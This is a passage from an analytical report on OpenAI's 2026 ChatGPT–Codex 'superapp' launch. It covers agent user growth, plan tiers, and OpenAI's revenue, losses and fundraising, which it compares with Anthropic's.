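| Models that recognise what a user wants, so the prompts can go | A menu for switching between Work and Codex |
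| A personal agent for home and work | Launch examples about budgets, marketing campaigns and sales meetings |

OpenAI went further with Codex on the desktop than Criddle had described, but less far on the web and on phones. According to The Deep View, Alex Embiricos told reporters in early June that the company would put all of Codex inside ChatGPT. A month later, phone users could check in ChatGPT on supported Codex tasks running on their computers but could not select Codex as a mode.

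The plan also offered little for consumers at launch. OpenAI suggested that new users start with a familiar task, such as analysing a monthly budget or preparing for a sales meeting. This advice fits the push for business customers better than Sottiaux's talk of an agent for every part of life.

The menu was a bigger departure from the plan, because Embiricos had wanted to spare users a choice between modes. Andrew Ambrosino, who led work on the combined app, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that Work and Codex had the same abilities. The toggle changed only "the experience that you have around it", he said, with Codex better suited to digging into the code itself. Asked why the app did not choose for the user, he said that in many cases OpenAI "can't necessarily tell what you want". If so, the models were not yet good enough for the simpler product that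 OpenAI had described.

Ambrosino called the app "the start of the superapp". When Big Technology asked how OpenAI would compete with Anthropic, which had combined similar tools earlier, he said that going first "has its weaknesses sometimes" and that OpenAI had now seen how such products should work. His answer supports the view that OpenAI was following a rival. The published interview notes include no comment from him on revenue or the listing.

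### Which customers got what

| Plan | Work on web and mobile | Models in Work and Codex | "Ultra" setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Not included at launch | GPT-5.6 Terra | No |
| Plus and Business | Within a few days | Sol, Terra and Luna | In Codex only |
| Pro and Enterprise | From July 9 | Sol, Terra and Luna | In Work and Codex |

Every plan, including Free, had Chat, Work and Codex in the desktop app. Sol was the strongest of the three models and Luna the cheapest. Ultra uses several agents in parallel on one job.

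OpenAI started the rollout with Pro, Enterprise and its education plan, Edu, and reached its other paying customers a few days later. Putting Pro and Enterprise first could suggest a commercial motive, because those customers pay the most, but the inclusion of Edu and the short wait for everyone else weaken that explanation. OpenAI may also have staggered the release to avoid overloading its computers.

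The ultra setting is better evidence that OpenAI was trying to sell upgrades. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could use it to write software but not to prepare a report, although the same technology runs both modes. A consultant on Plus who wanted several agents to work on a client's presentation would have had to move to Pro, which cost $100 or more.

OpenAI metered Work the same way as Codex, so people who give Work the longest tasks are the first to need a larger plan or credits.

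In large organisations, an employee who runs out of credits can ask an administrator for more, but must describe the project and explain the need. The administrator can raise only that person's limit. This protects the employer from a surprise bill. It also helps OpenAI, because a manager is more likely to approve credits that the sales team needs to finish a bid this week than a general increase in the software budget.

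### Why OpenAI let people use agents for free

Most people will not pay $20 to find out what an agent does, but some who try one for free will come to depend on it and subscribe or ask their employer to buy seats.

*The Super App Gambit*, a post on a blog about Codex, called the merger a "distribution play" rather than an improvement to the product. It pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Code, the main rival to OpenAI's coding agent, required a paid plan, so curious programmers could now try OpenAI's agent for less. It warned that if few of them went on to pay, OpenAI would have added costs without adding revenue.

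Whether free trials of the agent make money for OpenAI depends on what each trial costs and how many people subscribe. Suppose each trial uses $2 of computing, and each subscriber brings OpenAI $10 a month after computing costs and stays for ten months. OpenAI breaks even if one person in 50 subscribes. If only one in 100 does, it loses an average of $1 on everyone who tries the agent. People who use their free allowance every month and never pay increase the loss.

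In July, free users got Terra, the middle model, which cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens through the API. At those rates, the 20-step bug fix would have cost about 80 cents, assuming that repeated text costs a tenth as much as new text. By October, free users had GPT-6 Luna, on which the same fix costs about 3 cents. These are OpenAI's prices, not its costs, but a drop that large suggests that offering free agents as a trial had become much cheaper.

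The desktop requirement also limited the expense, because people who used ChatGPT only on their phones or in a web browser did not get the free version of Work. But those people never saw the product OpenAI hoped to sell them, so moving as many people as possible from free chat to paid agents was probably not OpenAI's only aim.

### Complaints about chat, and OpenAI's reply

The first version of the desktop app opened in Work. Siegler, in *The ChatGPT "Super App" Sort of Super Sucks*, complained that Chat had become a small item in the sidebar, below "New task", "Scheduled" and "Plugins". Clicking it opened a pop-up box at the bottom of the window instead of the familiar full chat screen. He thought "ChatGPT Work" sounded like a version for the office. He praised only the slider that let users choose between faster and smarter answers.

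Siegler thought Anthropic's success and the growth of Codex had made OpenAI feel it had to make the change. He also worried that OpenAI was giving up on consumers, or would use its huge audience mainly to earn money from ads. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the redesign, since Facebook's users hated the News Feed at first and it became one of the company's best decisions.

The opening screen could have had a commercial effect. Siegler found he could type ordinary questions into the Work box and get answers as before. OpenAI presumably counted those questions against his agent allowance, and perhaps counted him as a Work user.

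Other parts of the design don't fit easily with an aggressive sales plan. ChatGPT's website still opened in Chat, with a switch at the top for Work. Updating the old Mac app only installed a newer version of it, so most people who wanted the new app had to download it themselves. Siegler guessed that OpenAI expected people who downloaded a desktop app to have work to do and casual users to stay on the web. That seems reasonable, and it would mean OpenAI was pushing agents hardest at the people most likely to want them.

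The harshest critic was John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. His launch-day post, *Today's the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026), compared the size of the old app, 159 megabytes, with that of the new one, 1.5 gigabytes. Two days later, Gruber (2026) quoted OpenAI's help page, which he thought read like a hostile review. According to the page, Work conversations from the web did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer where they had started.

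Power users complained too, not only people who wanted a simple chatbot. Every's *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026) described a revolt among them. They were the users OpenAI most needed to keep if heavy use of agents was going to bring in money.

OpenAI responded within a week. On July 16 it put chat history and projects back in the sidebar, made it easy to switch between Chat and Work, and synchronised the history of both across the web, phones and computers. Tasks that used local files remained on one machine. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a post in which Sottiaux wrote that there were things OpenAI "didn't get totally quite right on the first try". A month earlier he had said that OpenAI preferred a series of small releases because "you can't really afford to do a big splash and be wrong", according to *Meet the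 OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*.

Siegler wrote that chat was "front and center" again and that the app was usable, though still bloated. Gruber was dissatisfied and wanted OpenAI to restore the two apps' old names. He argued that ChatGPT had a billion users because it was simple, and that the people now in charge could not understand why those users were not running Codex and had tried to fix that by giving Codex the ChatGPT name.

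Gruber had no inside information, but his explanation is close to the "gateway" idea that OpenAI's executives reportedly held. OpenAI quickly put chat back when steering people towards agents made ordinary chat harder to use, which suggests that the plan had limits.

### Growth after the launch

At launch, OpenAI said that more than 5 million people used Codex every week and that more than 1 million of them used it for work outside software development. Both numbers were consistent with what it had published on June 2, so they show little about growth in the weeks before the launch.

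OpenAI announced 6 million users of Codex and Work on July 12 and 9 million by July 16. Bao Yilong reported 10 million on July 21 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, a Wallstreetcn article on the growth in agent users. The figure was over 35 million at OpenAI's annual developer conference on September 29, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), and it had passed 40 million by October. That was only about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

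These totals, unlike the 5 million, include Work as well as Codex. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the million-a-day growth, criticized OpenAI for not explaining what counted as an active user. Outsiders also could not tell how many of the new users were ChatGPT customers who had opened Work once out of curiosity.

OpenAI was also relaxing its limits on heavy use at the same time. At 6 million users, it suspended the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers and reset everyone's allowance. At 7 million, it gave users a reset they could save for later, and further resets followed at 8 million and 9 million. 字母榜 compared these giveaways of computing power to a continuous sales promotion.

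These giveaways probably reduced sales of credits, at least for a few weeks, and they strained OpenAI's computers. In the first 48 hours, traffic was about twice the previous peak, according to Dong. OpenAI would probably have earned more from agents that month by keeping the limits, but it seems to have cared more about winning users while people were comparing its new model with Anthropic's. Anthropic did much the same, resetting its own customers' limits after GPT-5.6 came out, and Sottiaux responded publicly with "I smell fear", Every reported.

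### From July to December

OpenAI filled several gaps in September. At its developer conference, it announced a Codex phone app and a cloud version whose tasks users could continue on a phone, in a browser or on a computer, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event. These changes brought the product closer to what Embiricos had promised in June.

The launch included a more ambitious version of the partner services. Shipper (2026) wrote in *Vibe Check* that outside developers could now build whole apps inside ChatGPT, which would recommend them automatically in conversations. These recommendations resemble the Canva prompts that the Financial Times described in June. Shipper thought OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become an operating system for work. Subscribers could also use their ChatGPT allowance in products from about 15 partners, which gives them a reason to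 keep paying even if they spend less time in ChatGPT itself.

OpenAI was more openly commercial with Dots, agents that keep working when the user is away. It offered them first to Pro and Business Premium customers. Plus subscribers, who had waited only a few days for Work, had to wait until December for Dots.

At a press briefing on December 2, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. This was widely compared with the 50 million it had reported in February, but Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, pointed out that the earlier number covered only consumers, while the new one includes businesses. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gave February's business figure as more than 9 million paying users. Adding the two produces a fairer comparison:

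| | February 2026 | December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 59 million | 100 million | Up 69% |
| Weekly users | 900 million | 1.2 billion | Up 33% |
| Paying users as a share of weekly users | 6.6% | 8.3% | Up 1.8 points |

These numbers are all rounded, and OpenAI may not have counted business users the same way both times. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are business seats or whether they include education accounts. Still, the number of paying users clearly grew faster than the total number of users.

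### Did free users start to pay?

No public data shows that Codex or Work turned free users into paying ones. The increase in subscribers began in February, more than four months before the launch, and OpenAI has not published a July total that would separate growth before the launch from growth after it. Some new subscribers may not have used the free version for long. Others may have moved to a company account because their employer bought one, or taken the $8 Go plan to use ordinary chat more.

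Agent use alone cannot account for most of the subscriptions. In October, 40 million people used Codex or Work each week. Even if all of them were paying, they would make up only 40% of December's 100 million subscribers. The share could be higher if the number of agent users grew a lot in November, but it is probably lower because the 40 million include people on free plans.

Revenue figures do not settle the question either. Third-quarter revenue rose by almost half, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked to newer models and products for businesses. Much of that growth could have come from existing business customers using OpenAI's products more.

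To show that the free version leads to sales, OpenAI would need to report how many people who first opened Work or Codex on the free plan were paying three or six months later. It would also need to compare them with similar free users who had only chatted, because people who try a new work tool may have been more likely to subscribe anyway. In July, Bao called turning ChatGPT's free audience into paying agent users the key question for OpenAI's business. In his December memo, Brockman told staff to focus on revenue instead of "proxy" measures such as weekly users, 凤凰网 reported. The figure of 40 million Codex and Work users is also a proxy for revenue.

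## OpenAI's revenue, losses and fundraising in 2026

OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, 2.7 times as much as in 2025, and expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than its business brings in. It still had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money. But its plans for the rest of the decade require far more than that, and by December private investors were reluctant to provide even $20 billion.

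### What outsiders knew in June

When Criddle's article on the redesign appeared on June 7, outsiders knew much more about OpenAI's revenue than about its losses. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* had put annualised revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion two months later. Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI expected revenue to exceed $280 billion in 2030. The Next Web calculated that this would require more than tenfold growth in four years, and warned that the $852 billion valuation from March depended on that growth.

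OpenAI's 2025 accounts leaked about nine days after Criddle's article. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cited the Financial Times for total spending of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, above OpenAI's own target. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put revenue at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Sales grew so quickly that annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was 64% higher than revenue for the full year.

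Criddle had written, without citing a source, that OpenAI was under pressure to find a path to profitability. A $21 billion loss makes that plausible, but the pressure did not come from a shortage of cash. OpenAI burned only $8 billion in cash in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a later report by The Information.

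When OpenAI confirmed the superapp in March, it was burning about $1.2 billion a month and was days away from closing a $122 billion funding round. At that pace, the new money would have lasted eight years. OpenAI expected the pace to rise, and in February had forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. A need to show investors how it would pay for later spending could explain the decision to merge the products, but an urgent shortage of cash cannot.

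### Figures that came out later

In mid-August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report on OpenAI's annualised revenue. A source told Reuters that annualised revenue was almost $50 billion by September, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly triple the year-earlier figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

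The most informative figures came out around December 1. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the cash forecasts, and the Financial Times reported a third-quarter operating loss of about $13.5 billion. Both publications also reported a forecast that revenue would triple to $105 billion in 2027, which the Financial Times said OpenAI had given to investors. Dina (2026) covered both reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

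Earlier reporting supports the $13.5 billion figure. In November, the Wall Street Journal, using a document for investors, reported a third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion, excluding stock-based pay. People familiar with the matter told the paper that this pay came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the quarter. Adding that pay gives $13.5 billion, the figure reported in December for the same three months.

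On December 4, the Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal fourth-quarter revenue targets and that growth had stalled since the end of September, according to News.at's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Over $280 billion in 2030 | Forecast revenue | Fortune |
| March | $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, over $25 billion at the end of February | Annualised revenue | The Standard |
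| Mid-June | $13.07 billion in 2025 | Revenue earned in the year | TechSpot |
| Mid-June | $21 billion in 2025 | Loss, matching revenue minus total spending of $34 billion | TechSpot |
| August 14 | About to pass $40 billion | Annualised revenue | Semafor |
| September | $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 | Forecast negative free cash flow, which is close to cash burn | Dina |
| October 8 | Almost $50 billion for September | Annualised revenue | KSL |
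| November 11 | About $10 billion in the third quarter | Revenue earned in the quarter | EconoTimes |
| November 11 | $10.1 billion in the second quarter, $10.9 billion in the third | Operating loss without pay in shares | 金融界 |
| December 1 | About $13.5 billion in the third quarter | Operating loss with pay in shares | Dina |
| December 1 | $8 billion in 2025, $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | Cash burn | 杨 |
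| December 1 | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | Forecast cash burn | The Information |
| December 1 | $35 billion in 2026, $105 billion in 2027 | Forecast revenue | Dina |
| December 4 | Below target in the fourth quarter, amount unknown | Revenue against OpenAI's internal plan | News.at |

Only the first two rows were public when Criddle's article came out.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

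OpenAI initially indicated that its annualised revenue for September was $70 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The corrected figure was $50 billion, according to Mills' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

The $70 billion annualised figure cannot have been September's revenue multiplied by 12, because that would put September at $5.8 billion. OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter, so July and August would have brought in only $2.1 billion each, less than an average month in the second quarter. But annualised revenue was already close to $40 billion by mid-August, or $3.3 billion a month.

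The corrected figure of almost $50 billion a year fits much better, since it implies revenue of about $4.1 billion in September. If August revenue was $3.3 billion, that leaves $2.6 billion for July, a little above the second-quarter average. OpenAI may have based the $70 billion on a projection, or on sales that do not count as revenue under accounting rules, but it has not publicly explained the difference.

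The mistake mattered because OpenAI was trying to sell shares. In September it was asking for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, or 20 times revenue of $70 billion but 28 times revenue of $50 billion. Investors who had relied on the $70 billion figure would have found they were being asked to pay 40% more for each dollar of revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, wrote that investors had not forgotten the mistake and were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances.

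### How much of the growth came from businesses?

OpenAI says that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled. In the spring, OpenAI had reported that businesses supplied 40% of its revenue, and their share may still have been 40% at the start of the quarter.

| Annualised revenue, with June's total set at 100 | End of June | End of September |
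|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 40 | 80 |
| Everything else | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 170 |
| Business share | 40% | 47% |

These assumptions allow a business share of at most 47%, because total growth was "more than" 70%. But Brockman said that businesses supplied over half of third-quarter revenue, which would be impossible if their share had risen to only 47% by the end of the quarter.

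The 40% figure was probably out of date. If businesses' share of revenue was 45% at the end of June, and business revenue then doubled while total revenue grew 70%, both linearly, businesses would have supplied half of the quarter's revenue. Their share would have reached 53% by the end of September. A rise from 40% in the spring to 45% by the end of June is plausible, since OpenAI was aiming for 50% by December. This assumes that OpenAI counted the same customers as businesses each time.

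Revenue from everything else would still have grown by 45% to 50% in three months, so consumers mattered too. Advertising contributed only a little of that growth. In August, OpenAI said its ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That was about 2.5% of its total annualised revenue and less than $1 a year per non-subscriber. At that rate, persuading 1% of non-subscribers to take the $20 Plus plan would have brought in more than twice as much as advertising to all of them. This favours the "gateway" strategy on revenue, though the ads were only about six months old.

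Some of OpenAI's business growth came from API sales, which didn't depend on redesigning ChatGPT as a superapp. 金融界 cited The Information as saying that demand for new language and image models had raised API revenue.

### Smaller losses per dollar, larger losses overall

In the second quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue, excluding stock-based compensation. In the third quarter, it lost $1.09 per dollar, so it could fairly claim that its margin was improving.

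OpenAI's costs were still growing by more than its revenue. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while the loss grew by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The loss per dollar of revenue fell only because OpenAI had previously been spending even more, about $2.50 for every dollar it earned.

Losses will keep growing until an extra dollar of revenue costs OpenAI less than a dollar. The $1.24 includes research and new computing capacity that may not bring in revenue until later, so it does not measure how profitable Codex or ChatGPT is. But the third quarter's fast growth did not bring OpenAI closer to breaking even in dollar terms. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal as saying that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

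Cash burn rose much more sharply than the operating loss. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to burn an average of $13.8 billion in each of the other three to reach $45 billion for the year. That average is more than its operating loss, excluding stock compensation, in either the second or the third quarter. OpenAI was therefore probably paying for things not yet recorded as expenses, such as equipment or prepaid computing.

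Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*, noted that OpenAI had once not expected to burn that much until 2028. The expected burn rose even though the $35 billion revenue forecast is about 16% above an earlier one, which must have been close to $30 billion. If customers paid within the year, OpenAI would take in about $5 billion more than planned and burn $20 billion more, so it would spend roughly $25 billion more than it had intended.

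### Can OpenAI triple its revenue in 2027?

In 2026 revenue is growing about 2.7-fold, and OpenAI forecasts that it will triple in 2027, from a much larger base.

The sum is less extreme than it sounds, because OpenAI is already earning more each month than it did on average in 2026. 杨 forecasts revenue of nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter, or about $52 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI would need to average twice that pace, which would require revenue to grow by about 30% every quarter. It would then earn $37 billion in the last quarter of 2027, more than in all of 2026.

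Revenue of $13 billion in the fourth quarter would be 30% more than in the third, but most of that increase took place before October. If every month of the fourth quarter had matched September, revenue would have been about $12.4 billion. The 30% increase therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is already growing at the required rate, and the forecast fits the Journal's report that growth had stalled.

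One weak quarter after a very strong one doesn't prove that OpenAI's growth is over. The company had just launched ChatGPT Work and a new set of models, so some customers may have signed up in September instead of later. Price competition could last longer than that effect. Semafor reported that customers who wanted to spend less were turning to Chinese AI companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had to release cheaper models of their own.

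The cash forecast depends heavily on the revenue forecast. If OpenAI takes in $105 billion and burns $40 billion, it must pay out $145 billion, compared with about $80 billion in 2026. The table shows what happens if revenue falls short while spending stays the same.

| Revenue in 2027 | Compared with 2026 | Cash burn with payments of $145 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion | 3 times | $40 billion |
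| $80 billion | 2.3 times | $65 billion |
| $52 billion | 1.5 times | $93 billion |

In practice OpenAI would cut spending before it reached the last row, and fewer customers would need less computing. It is unclear how much OpenAI could cut, because it can cancel a research project within weeks but may have to pay for computing it has already ordered.

OpenAI also assumes that growth will become cheaper. It projects that revenue will rise by $70 billion between 2026 and 2027 and cash payments by $65 billion, or 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The third-quarter figure of $1.24 is only roughly comparable because it measured accounting costs rather than cash, but the assumed drop is clear. To meet these projections, OpenAI would need to grow faster than it has since September and get a better return on its spending.

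### Why OpenAI loses more than Anthropic

Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, about 4% of OpenAI's. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lost more in those three months than Anthropic had in its history.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs (revenue plus loss) | $23.5 billion | $17.6 billion |
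| Operating loss, with pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |

OpenAI lost about $12.9 billion more than Anthropic. Anthropic's higher revenue explains $7 billion of that gap and OpenAI's higher costs explain $5.9 billion, though many accounts blame OpenAI's spending. If OpenAI had cut its costs to Anthropic's level, it would still have lost about $7.6 billion.

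This split depends partly on how Anthropic reports some of its sales, which it records gross, counting its partners' cut in both revenue and costs. Without that cut, revenue would explain less of the gap and costs would explain more, but the losses would stay the same.

杨, following The Information, attributes OpenAI's cash outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware development. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, the biggest deal was with Oracle, worth $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI also had a $100 billion alliance with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts' worth of hardware. The Oracle contract equals more than eight years of OpenAI's revenue at the 2026 level.

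A computing contract generally becomes a cost only when the supplier delivers the capacity. OpenAI signed many of its contracts on the assumption that it would have far more customers by the time the data centres opened. If those customers arrive late, OpenAI pays for capacity before it earns money from it. That probably explains part of the jump in spending in the second half of 2026. Spread evenly from 2026 to 2030, the $750 billion computing bill would be $150 billion a year, nearly twice OpenAI's total spending in 2026, so most of it must fall in later years.

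Anthropic has also made large commitments, at least $441 billion by Tully's count, but it has more revenue to pay for them. Its commitments equal about six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, compared with nearly 19 years for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total is a forecast and the two totals may not cover the same kinds of contract.

OpenAI also has expenses that Anthropic has mostly avoided. It is developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device, and it serves about 1.1 billion people who have no subscription. OpenAI does not disclose the cost of serving them, but $1 of computing per person per month would total $3.3 billion a quarter, around one-fourth of the operating loss.

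Anthropic and OpenAI differ even more in cash flow than in losses. Anthropic took in $2.6 billion more than it spent in the third quarter, while OpenAI was using up several billion dollars a month.

### Filed accounts and leaked ones

Readers have more reason to trust Anthropic's $567 million figure than OpenAI's $13.5 billion, even if both are right. Anthropic's comes from its SEC filings, while OpenAI's comes from people who spoke to reporters.

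Anthropic's quarterly figures since its last full year can be unaudited, although its accounts are commonly described as audited. These figures are still much more reliable than leaked ones because SEC staff can question them, the company has to state the accounting rules it used, and investors can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its figures in this way. The investor document the Journal used left out pay in shares, which reduced the reported loss by about a fifth. Leaked figures also come without the footnotes that would explain what they include, and the people who leak them may have their own reasons. The resulting errors can be large. Before the September correction, OpenAI had given investors deciding whether to buy its shares a figure that was 40% too high.

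The leaked loss is still useful. The Journal and the Financial Times reported figures that agree once pay in shares is included, and the revenue figures from different months and outlets are consistent. The third-quarter loss could plausibly be off by a billion dollars, but that would barely change the comparison with Anthropic. The forecasts for 2027 deserve much less trust because OpenAI gave them to the people it was asking for money.

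### The $122 billion round in March

At the end of March, OpenAI secured $122 billion from more than 25 investors at a valuation of $852 billion. The investors included SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article.

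The size of the round was a sign of confidence in OpenAI, but some investors had reasons to invest beyond the value of the shares. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips for OpenAI's data centres. Money it invests can come back as sales, so it might accept a higher share price than a pension fund would.

Two weeks later, some investors were complaining about OpenAI's new direction. An early backer told the Financial Times that ChatGPT was a business with a billion users, growing by 50% to 100% a year, and asked, "what are you doing talking about enterprise and code?" The backer called the company "deeply unfocused". Friar replied that any suggestion investors did not support the strategy "defies the facts", and cited the funding round.

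This complaint complicates the theory that OpenAI turned to coding and business customers to please investors, because investors had no single opinion for it to follow. At least one thought the company was giving up its main advantage. Others may well have wanted the change, and buyers in a public offering could want something different from what an early backer wants.

### The autumn round

In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and it lowered the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It had raised about $11 billion by November 6 and then gave investors more time to commit the rest. The valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion that Blake reported in November was therefore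 closer to OpenAI's original target than to the valuation investors had accepted.

The $1.25 trillion valuation is "pre-money", meaning it excludes the new investment (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, it will be worth $1.27 trillion on paper and the new investors will own about 1.6% of it.

An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. Existing shareholders have a reason to help that has little to do with the price, because they may have to lower the value of the shares they already own if a round fails.

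Anthropic's listing made the round harder to sell, because investors who wanted a stake in a large AI company could now buy shares in one that was growing just as fast and losing very little. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the paper. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion, while Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports more than $100 billion. Anthropic's shares sold above the range its banks had published, but its $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion first expected, and by December it had slipped to $1.4 trillion.

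OpenAI's timing was also unlucky. AI shares were falling because of worries about spending and about tighter regulation after the midterm elections. One investor said the "air has come out of the bubble". Some investors who turned OpenAI down in November might have bought at the same price in the spring.

### Is OpenAI short of cash?

OpenAI burned through an average of about $4.6 billion a month in the last three quarters of 2026. At that rate, the $11 billion it raised in the autumn would last less than two and a half months, and even the full $20 billion would last only a little over four.

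But OpenAI can also draw on its earlier money. Suppose it had $100 billion at the end of September, burned $14 billion in the fourth quarter and received all of the $11 billion. It would start 2027 with $97 billion. OpenAI is not expected to make a profit in 2027, but on its own forecast it would still end the year with $57 billion without raising more.

In a July presentation, which the Financial Times reported in September, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion it now expects to use in 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, an average of $64 billion a year. At that rate, the $57 billion left at the end of 2027 would run out before the end of 2028. The date is approximate because the calculation combines forecasts from July and December, but OpenAI clearly cannot carry out its plans with the money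 it has.

OpenAI will also need more money well before its current funds run out, because the suppliers that build its data centres want to know that it can pay for them for years. Like Anthropic, OpenAI intends to borrow, but it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. An IPO that raised $60 billion, the minimum that Reuters reported in 2025, would cover about one year of the cash burn OpenAI expects after 2027. OpenAI therefore has a strong financial reason to list in the next couple of years, but much less financial reason to choose any particular month.

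### Is it really worth more than in March?

OpenAI's defenders can point to its fundraising and revenue growth as evidence that it is not in distress. In the autumn it raised $11 billion in a falling market. If the number of shares stayed about the same, investors paid 47% more per share than the price implied by the March valuation eight months earlier. Over roughly the same period, its annualised revenue doubled from about $25 billion to almost $50 billion.

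This argument has some merit, but investors bought less than 1% of the company for $11 billion. A few buyers can set the price for such a small stake, and OpenAI could not find enough of them to sell the 1.6% it was offering. In an IPO it would have to sell several times as much. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly.

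Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation is about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 31 times its own. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $824 billion, slightly less than in March. The two companies' valuations are about 11% apart, but an investor in both told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

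A higher multiple could be justified if OpenAI were going to grow faster or earn much more from its billion users than it does now. The two companies grew at about the same rate in the third quarter, so OpenAI's valuation depends heavily on revenue it has not yet earned, either from people who use ChatGPT for free or from businesses it hopes to win from Anthropic.
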